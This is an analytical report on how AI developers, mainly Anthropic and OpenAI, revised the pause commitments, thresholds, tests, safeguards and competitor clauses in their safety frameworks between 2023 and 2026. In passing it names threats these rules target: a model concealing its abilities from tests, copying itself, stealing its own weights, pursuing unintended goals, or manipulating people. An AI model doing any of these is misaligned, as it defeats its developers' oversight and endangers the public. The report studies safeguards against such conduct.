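# How AI Developers Change Their Commitments to Pause, and How Those Changes Can Be Controlled

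## What is a pause commitment, and who can change it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle the most severe risks from their models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many of these frameworks contain a pause commitment, a published statement that the developer will delay or stop training or releasing a model if certain conditions arise.

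A developer that makes a pause commitment tries to decide in advance, while the dangerous model is still hypothetical, whether it will pause and when it will resume. A developer can also decide to pause as events unfold, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic can also decide when that pause ends. Whether a pause commitment settles these decisions in advance depends a good deal on how easily the developer can change it in the meantime.

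### How an if-then commitment works

Most pause commitments have an if-then form. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will wait until required protections are in place. The rule needs a threshold (the level of capability that calls for more protection), a test of whether a model has reached it, a set of required safeguards, and a requirement to stop if those safeguards are missing. The OECD, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared thresholds to the number of hot days that makes a heatwave, since both are lines that people draw across a continuum so that they can act on it.

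Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His threshold is a model that can coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and would have a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of succeeding with the model's help.

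Researchers can't directly test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because the test would involve making one. They can instead ask volunteers to carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024, the most common method was simply to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than advising on a real project, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model could help with a real weapon. Once models do well on these questions, the developer must either find a harder test or assume that the threshold is near.

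Under Karnofsky's safeguards, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means halting development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold.

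A pause commitment is attractive partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the risk. It gives early protections to those who expect dangerous models soon, and requires little more than some testing from those who expect them late or never.

### Where the commitments came from

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks on 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In it, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It placed its own models at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of copying themselves without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could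 meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic would test models during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in technique, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly failed to trigger a test could therefore grow fourfold before the next one and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

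OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a "beta" framework that covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Safety work on the model could continue during a stop. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

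Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was looser. It defined thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to match safeguards to thresholds case by case. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer. The company could therefore respond without pausing by implementing additional protocols, which could include more precise early-warning tests.

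At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could "keep risks below the thresholds".

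METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for updates to the framework.

### Who writes the rule, applies it and amends it

The developer writes, applies and can change its own pause commitment, though who inside the company has the last word varies. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its models have crossed them. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, and agreed to publish any change and their reasons but not to ask anyone's permission.

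Anthropic's first policy shows how closely these roles can overlap. If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the investigation showed that the model was close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If Anthropic instead concluded that the test had been "overly conservative" and that the model was not close to posing the higher risk, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. There is a good reason to allow this, since a test designed to trigger early will sometimes trigger unnecessarily. But it lets the company whose training is paused decide whether the test was wrong and then replace it.

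Anthropic's board of directors had sign-off on amendments, meaning they could not take effect until the board approved them. The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the board, but it did not need the trust's agreement. At OpenAI, staff could propose a change with the evidence for and against it, and an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the case. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and could do so without the group. The board could reverse the decision.

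Anthropic's current arrangement is similar to its first. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current in December 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models and makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework", although some jurisdictions now impose legal duties relating to such documents.

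The roles could be separated further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a non-binding guide to good practice, recommended defining thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Outsiders could then check the developer's judgement. However, the guide also expressed doubt that such observations could reliably detect every risk, and advised companies to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well, both of which require discretion.

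### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it is worth making in advance but its maker no longer wants to keep it when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model will reach a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and expects the resulting delay to cost $1 billion. When the developer signs, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. In return, it gains trust from regulators, recruits who care about safety, and a deadline to motivate its security team. If it values those benefits at $200 million, it should sign.

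In the unlucky case, the delay costs the full billion, and the developer has already received much of the promise's benefit. It still has reason to stop, because the model might do harm, much of it to other people, and because breaking its word would damage its reputation. Amending the promise first reduces the damage to its reputation, because a company that has changed its policy has not technically violated it. All of this can happen even if the people who signed the promise meant it.

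Some provisions make a pause commitment easier to keep. In 2023 Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and the UK government guide suggested warning customers in advance that they might lose access. Competition makes the commitment harder to keep, because a rival can take customers and the lead from a company that pauses. For that case, the Carnegie Endowment primer suggested an escape clause that lets a developer set its commitments aside if someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. This is a form of what this report calls a competitor clause. Anthropic also cited rivals when it withdrew its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

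Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold indefinitely against "large commercial opportunities", and saw them as prototypes for regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took a similar view of the Seoul pledge. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he welcomed the pledge as an important step and said regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

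### Why the text has to change anyway

A framework that nobody could revise would soon become a bad one. In 2023, OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above 3, and compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it. It promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model, so it could not keep that promise without amending the document.

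Tests can turn out to have understated or overstated a model's danger. Better prompting or new tools can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, and Anthropic foresaw that a sufficiently advanced model might conceal what it can do. A model may also look more dangerous than it is because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data. The threat itself can change too. If defences against a kind of attack improve, a model that once needed strict protection may need less, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for that. Under that policy, however, the fact that other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

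One argument for letting developers revise their commitments easily is that they would be more willing to make precise ones. A developer that could never correct a mistaken threshold would have a strong reason to make it vague or very high from the start.

A company that has learned something and a company that wants to escape a delay will both say that the old rule was too strict. Outsiders can tell them apart, if at all, by the evidence, the timing and the people who made the decision. The rules that govern these things are called change control. They set out who may change a document, on what grounds, with what notice and with what record.

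### The parts that can change

A weakening is a change that makes a stop less likely, shorter or easier to avoid than under the earlier text. A developer can weaken a commitment through any of seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | How a change can weaken the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How capable a model must be before stronger rules apply | A higher threshold lets a more capable model stay below it. |
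| Test | How the developer finds out whether a model is there | Rarer or less searching tests let a dangerous model pass unnoticed. |
| Safeguards | What protection the developer must have in place | A lower standard lets the developer proceed with protection that stops fewer attackers. |
| Scope | Which models, risks and uses the rule covers | Leaving out a risk, or use inside the company, means that the rule never applies there. |
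| Exceptions | When the developer may set the rule aside | A new or wider competitor clause permits what the rule would otherwise forbid. |
| Decision-maker | Who judges the evidence and approves the next step | Removing a second approver makes it easier to get permission to proceed. |
| Consequence | What must happen if the safeguards are missing | Replacing "will stop" with "will consider stopping" turns a duty into an option. |

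These parts depend on one another, so a reader who checks only the threshold can miss a weakening elsewhere. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer. Testing after every eightfold increase instead would have let a model outgrow the buffer between two tests, even with the same threshold. A revision can also strengthen one part while weakening another, for example by adding a new risk to the scope but softening the consequence for all the others. For some parts, a developer can change what they require in practice without editing them. OpenAI noted in 2023 that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a safeguard, in which case the strictness of the pause would depend on how many parties OpenAI chose to trust.

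## What did Anthropic change in its policy from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it three times before the end of 2025. Version 2.0 (15 October 2024) replaced most of the text. Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) added thresholds and dropped a promise about future tests. Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) only narrowed the list of attackers that Anthropic's security had to stop.

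Each version ends with a changelog written by the company. The changelog for version 2.0 covers "the most notable changes", but comparing the two texts shows others, including a much wider competitor clause.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" in version 1.0. In version 2.0, it described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Both wordings imply a pause if the safeguards are late. Anthropic made bigger changes to the detailed rules, which set when the safeguards are due and what it may do without them.

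### Which dangers trigger stronger safeguards

In version 1.0, a model reached level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself. To test for these signs, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads an AI agent across poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached level 3 if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic then needed level 3 security before it could continue training.

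In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint, which a model would reach once it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of similar length. At that point, Anthropic would start testing for more serious abilities. It would also "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the level 3 security standard, which the earlier policy had required it to meet. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for level 3 protection. It gave no evidence for this in the changelog, but the new view is close to its 2023 view that a model at this level would probably be unable to survive in the real world. Its main worry then was that someone might steal the model and improve it.

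Anthropic also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, a danger that version 1.0 had mentioned only as a guess about level 4. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, defined as two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate in a single year. Anthropic estimated that each year in that period brought a 4.2-fold increase in the computing power used for leading models, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training, or about 35-fold in all. Two years of such progress would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. A model that crossed the threshold would need at least level 3 security, and Anthropic expected to require more. It also expected to have to make a strong case about the risk that the model would pursue goals its developers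 did not intend.

At the same time, the threshold for misuse became narrower. Version 1.0 covered any deliberate catastrophic harm, and Anthropic planned tests for weapons and cyberattacks. In version 2.0, the misuse threshold covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a watch list, promising to test for them before or after release and decide later whether they needed a threshold. It reasoned that the right threshold was still unclear and that the same cyber abilities might help defenders. The changelog does not mention this change.

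### How Anthropic decides whether a model is dangerous

Version 1.0 relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance, and a high enough score required the company to act. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even if people soon find somewhat better ways of using it. To make this case, Anthropic must identify the most likely routes to harm, run tests, try to draw out the model's full abilities and forecast how much further they might improve. It must also explain any low score and check that a badly designed test did not cause it. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

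This put the burden of proof on the developer, which was an improvement, but it also changed who had to agree. Under version 1.0, Anthropic needed the board's approval to replace a test that proved too cautious. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but they didn't need permission. Anthropic said it made the change partly because its best tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical. It also argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. But outsiders could no longer tell in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold.

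Anthropic also tested less often. Version 2.0 still required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but otherwise required it after six months of accumulated improvements instead of every three months, and allowed about another month to reach a decision. The longer interval matters most for an existing model that becomes more dangerous because people find better prompts or tools for it. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. That is plausible, but the new promise was also less exact. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to test "routinely" without saying how often, so a full assessment might begin after the six-month mark. They accepted that Anthropic did not intend this.

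Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic concluded that the science was not mature enough for it to determine how large the buffer should be. It had also admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to establish the buffer. Dropping the buffer may therefore have reduced protection only slightly in practice, but Anthropic had promised to keep that margin. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

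The rule about elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, changed in a similar way. Under version 1.0, a model counted as dangerous if anyone could unlock the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of what the model had cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million, the limit would be $1 million. Version 2.0 instead requires Anthropic to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to test versions of the model without safety features that could hide its abilities. The new rule could be stricter or looser than the old one, depending on which attackers Anthropic considers realistic.

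### What counts as adequate protection

In 2023, Anthropic listed specific safeguards for level 3. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to extract dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic or its customers would keep records of use for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 instead specified the required result and let Anthropic choose how to achieve it. To release a model, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 dropped the minimum number of hours, and records had to be kept only as long as "necessary".

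Anthropic wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as it learned more. A fixed list can become outdated, and a company could spend the required hours on a defence that does not work. But the new target leaves more room for judgement. Version 1.0 required that the experts fail to extract information that would significantly help with catastrophic misuse, while version 2.0 let them sometimes succeed, as long as attackers could not do so consistently. Version 2.0 also had no equivalent of the earlier promise to share vulnerabilities and incidents with other AI developers.

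The security standard became more detailed but covered fewer attackers. Anthropic now expected to devote roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to security and related work, and to have independent experts test its defences. But while version 1.0 promised that even states would be unable to steal a level 3 model "without significant expense", version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, a change the changelog describes as a clarification. Both versions excluded about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The changelog explicitly lists protection against distillation attacks, in which someone extracts a model's abilities by querying it on a large scale, as a removal from the level 2 standard. Anthropic reasoned that its level 2 models were not yet dangerous enough for these attacks to matter. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders from the level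 3 standard.

### What happens when the protection is late

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon before the level 3 safeguards are ready. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would pause training if the security measures were missing, and it could not release the model until the expert attacks had failed.

Version 2.0 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but provided "the same level of assurance", such as blocking the model's answers on certain subjects or using a weaker model for those subjects. They would share the plan with the board and the trust. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the level 3 security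 standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

This change weakens the policy in some cases and strengthens it in others. Interim measures give Anthropic a way to avoid a pause, and its own executives judge whether those measures are equivalent. But version 1.0 was more lenient about a model found to be dangerous after release. Anthropic would have stopped supplying the model to new customers while it checked for a serious emergency, but did not expect to have to withdraw it in most cases. Version 2.0 makes withdrawal the rule if interim measures fail. The changelog does not mention any of these differences.

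It also leaves out a change to Anthropic's preparations for a pause. In version 2.0, the company promised to prepare procedures for pausing, practise for such incidents and warn "internal stakeholders" that a pause might happen, but it dropped its 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for one. Anthropic will find it harder to accept a pause if it has not budgeted for one.

Outsiders and staff did gain better ways to see what Anthropic was doing. For each major decision, Anthropic would now write a Capability Report, with evidence about what the model could do, or a Safeguards Report, with evidence that its protections worked. It would seek criticism from its own staff and publish summaries when it released a model. It also promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than level 2 protection, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The review would cover whether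 Anthropic had followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its judgements about safety were right.

### How the competitor clause grew

In 2023, Anthropic allowed a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. AI would also have to be helpful in the defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. Otherwise, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not use rivals' dangerous models as an excuse to loosen them.

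The clause in version 2.0 is a footnote to section 7.1.7, on changes to the policy. It applies if any other leading developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

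In 2024, Anthropic could therefore loosen its rules even if the other developer was not a rogue actor and catastrophe was not imminent. Its justification was now that loosening them would make a disaster only slightly more likely, rather than that its AI might help to prevent one, as in 2023. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to consult governments before loosening its rules, but under the 2024 policy it would lobby them instead.

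A reasonable argument for the broader clause is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Anthropic may prevent little harm by pausing and may lose customers and influence. But several developers could reason this way at once, and together they could create the risk that each blames mostly on the others. Under the clause, Anthropic also has to judge what its rivals are doing, often with little information.

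Anthropic did not list the new clause in the changelog, and it kept the wording unchanged in version 2.1. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund traced the broadening and concluded that it had made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

People at Anthropic have since described this history in different ways. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had "always" warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is true from October 2024, but the only such warning in the 2023 policy concerned an extreme emergency. In the current policy, Anthropic overlooks the footnote and describes the previous policy as a promise to reduce its own risks "without regard to whether other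 frontier AI developers would do the same".

### The promise to define the next level's tests

Anthropic originally promised to define level 4 and its tests before training a level 3 model, and to do the same for each later level. That way, the company would always have rules for its next model without having to write every rule at the start. The order matters because a developer that writes a test after building the model can fit the test to the model.

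Anthropic had already loosened the promise in version 2.0. It had originally promised tests before training, but now it would add thresholds for level 4 and check a model against them before releasing it. In version 2.1 it dropped the general promise. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, so tying tests to levels added "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

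Version 2.1 extended that list with a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons, for example by helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists perform almost as well as a world-class state programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need level 4 protections, which it had not yet described. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that dramatically accelerated AI development would now need at least level 4 security. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need only level 3 security, whereas in version 2.0 Anthropic had expected to require more.

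Anthropic stated plainly in the changelog at the end of version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise. On its public update page, however, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. The page also has no redline of version 2.1, which would mark every insertion and deletion.

A few readers quoted the changelog entry in online discussions of version 2.1, but it drew wider attention only in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) accused the company of releasing the model without meeting its original promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define thresholds for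 level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests. It also corrected its article to acknowledge that a document linked from the update page discussed the change.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had described the abilities that would require level 4 protection, and it told the public that it had ruled out the need for it in Claude Opus 4. But it had not written the tests into its policy beforehand, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. The word "quietly" in the headline accurately describes the update page but not the changelog.

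### Which changes made the policy stronger or weaker

The verdicts below concern only the strength of the commitment. A weaker commitment can still be a better policy, for example if the old rule guarded against a danger that turned out to be small. Seven of the changes in version 2.0 weakened the commitment. Anthropic's changelog covers four of them but omits the narrower misuse threshold, the removal of the promise about finances and the broader competitor clause.

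| Version | Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Weaker | Anthropic must aim for level 3 security but need not have it. |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Stronger | A danger that had no formal threshold now requires safeguards. |
| 2.0 | Misuse threshold covers only certain weapons | Weaker | A model that is dangerous only for cyberattacks triggers no set safeguards. |
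| 2.0 | Affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Unclear | Anthropic bears the burden of proof, but can change its tests without board approval. |
| 2.0 | Testing interval rises from three months to six | Weaker | A model can become dangerous through better tools and go unnoticed for longer. |
| 2.0 | Sixfold buffer dropped | Weaker | Anthropic no longer promises a set margin between the test and the danger. |
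| 2.0 | Realistic attackers replace the 1 percent rule | Unclear | The effort required could be higher or lower than before. |
| 2.0 | Anthropic defines safeguards by their outcome | Unclear | It can adopt better defences, but has more room to judge its own work. |
| 2.0 | Security standards cover fewer attackers | Weaker | Anthropic can proceed without defences against targeted theft by states. |
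| 2.0 | Interim measures and withdrawal rules | Unclear | Substitutes can avert a pause, but withdrawal is firmer if they fail. |
| 2.0 | Promise to plan finances for a pause dropped | Weaker | A pause is harder to accept if the company has not budgeted for it. |
| 2.0 | New reports and outside review of procedures | Stronger | More people can see the evidence and object before or after a decision. |
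| 2.0 | Broader competitor clause | Weaker | Ordinary competition, and not only an emergency, can justify lower safeguards. |
| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stronger | It adds a point at which level 3 protection is no longer expected to be enough. |
| 2.1 | AI research threshold split in two | Unclear | Security rises for dramatic acceleration, but the expectation of more than level 3 disappears for the lower threshold. |
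| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Weaker | Anthropic can train a model before settling how to test for the next danger. |
| 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from level 3 security | Weaker | Anthropic can meet the standard without stopping them. |

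## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers change from 2023 to 2025?

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025, and again in April 2026. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025. xAI had called its framework a draft, and replaced it in August.

OpenAI made the largest changes. It said more plainly that it would halt development of the most dangerous models. It also dropped a category of risk, added a competitor clause, and removed several testing promises without listing those removals in its changelog.

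### When OpenAI may release or develop a model

In 2023, OpenAI allowed a model's release only if its risk after safeguards scored medium or lower, and its further development only if that risk scored high or lower. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, and both describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it needs such safeguards during development too.

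OpenAI's 2023 limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards, so the company could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its protections lowered the risk score to medium or below. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the change sound bigger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new rules a "rather large retreat" but conceded that in practice they worked much as before.

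OpenAI changed how it decides whether its safeguards work. In 2023, it planned to rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model that had explained how to make a pathogen but now refused would get a lower score. A lower score is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because a model that refuses a plain question may still answer a user who tricks it. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in version 2 and promised to assess each safeguard separately, for example by having experts attack it.

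Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), welcomed OpenAI's better method for measuring its safeguards but pointed out that the standard they must meet, "sufficiently minimize", does not specify how much risk may remain. The 2023 standard was more precise because OpenAI had defined medium risk for each category. For biological weapons, a medium-risk model could help existing experts but could not enable people with basic training to make a weapon.

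OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This seems inconsistent with the 2023 rule, which allowed the release only of models rated medium or below. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the lower levels go because they had helped people compare what different models could do, though he wrote that one could argue they did nothing, since every decent model would now be at least medium.

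OpenAI's rule for Critical models became firmer. In 2023, OpenAI would continue improving such a model's abilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. Under version 2 of its framework, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the plainest pause commitments any developer has published. But OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that an upcoming model might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

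### Which abilities count as Critical

A firm commitment to halt protects people only if dangerous models trigger it, and OpenAI also changed the triggers. OpenAI's 2023 criteria classed a model as critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, steal its own weights past current security, or carry out AI research by itself. OpenAI's example of such research was finding a way to train models with half the computing power.

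In version 2, OpenAI kept only the research trigger and set it much higher. The model must either be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or speed up progress so much that OpenAI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. Mowshowitz calculated that at that rate, the company would be about three generations further on before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI treats the speedup as a lagging indicator, so a model should meet the agent criterion first, but a superhuman researcher is also far more capable than the system OpenAI described in 2023.

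OpenAI moved self-copying to a new list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting a level at which it would pause. It argued that researchers did not yet understand the threat well enough. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a new benchmark that suggested models were already close to being able to copy themselves. Some of the old protection may remain, because a model that could break out by hacking OpenAI's own systems might still count as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the list, reasoning that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It listed both moves in the changelog.

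OpenAI made its other thresholds stricter in some ways and looser in others. For biological and chemical weapons, it now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, which is stricter because a new model can't pass merely by being no more helpful than last year's. But OpenAI also dropped one of the three triggers for Critical, which covered a model that would enable anyone to make a known weapon. It could now keep developing such a model under the rules for High capability. The changelog doesn't mention that the trigger was removed. For cyberattacks, one of the tests for Critical used to require a model to find serious flaws "across all software projects". It now requires a model to find them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". That test is easier to meet, so OpenAI would have to halt sooner.

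OpenAI also extended its rules to cover more of its internal activity, including powerful agents that only its staff use. Before using a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful goals. The 2023 framework had only one sentence on that danger.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI would have rated a model high for persuasion if it were as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2 has no thresholds for persuasion and does not include it as a research category.

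OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as influence operations.

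There is a reasonable case for the removal. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to test before release and harder to define than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he remained somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

Mowshowitz objected that the harm could be impossible to undo in practice, because the people persuaded may not want to undo it. Usage rules also take effect mainly after release, when the public is already using a highly persuasive model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave a risk less priority just as their models approached it.

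Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already been rated medium for persuasion. A medium rating did not prevent release, so dropping the persuasion category lifted no restriction on those models. It did remove two limits on future models, which had barred OpenAI from releasing a model still rated high after safeguards and from further developing one still rated critical. The change therefore weakened OpenAI's commitments, and OpenAI announced it openly.

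### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The one in version 2 applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then change the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only on these conditions:

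- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. Anthropic could use its clause when a rival was about to pass a threshold, and did not promise to stay safer than the rival. But Anthropic would then have to invest in persuading the US government to regulate, which OpenAI did not promise to do.

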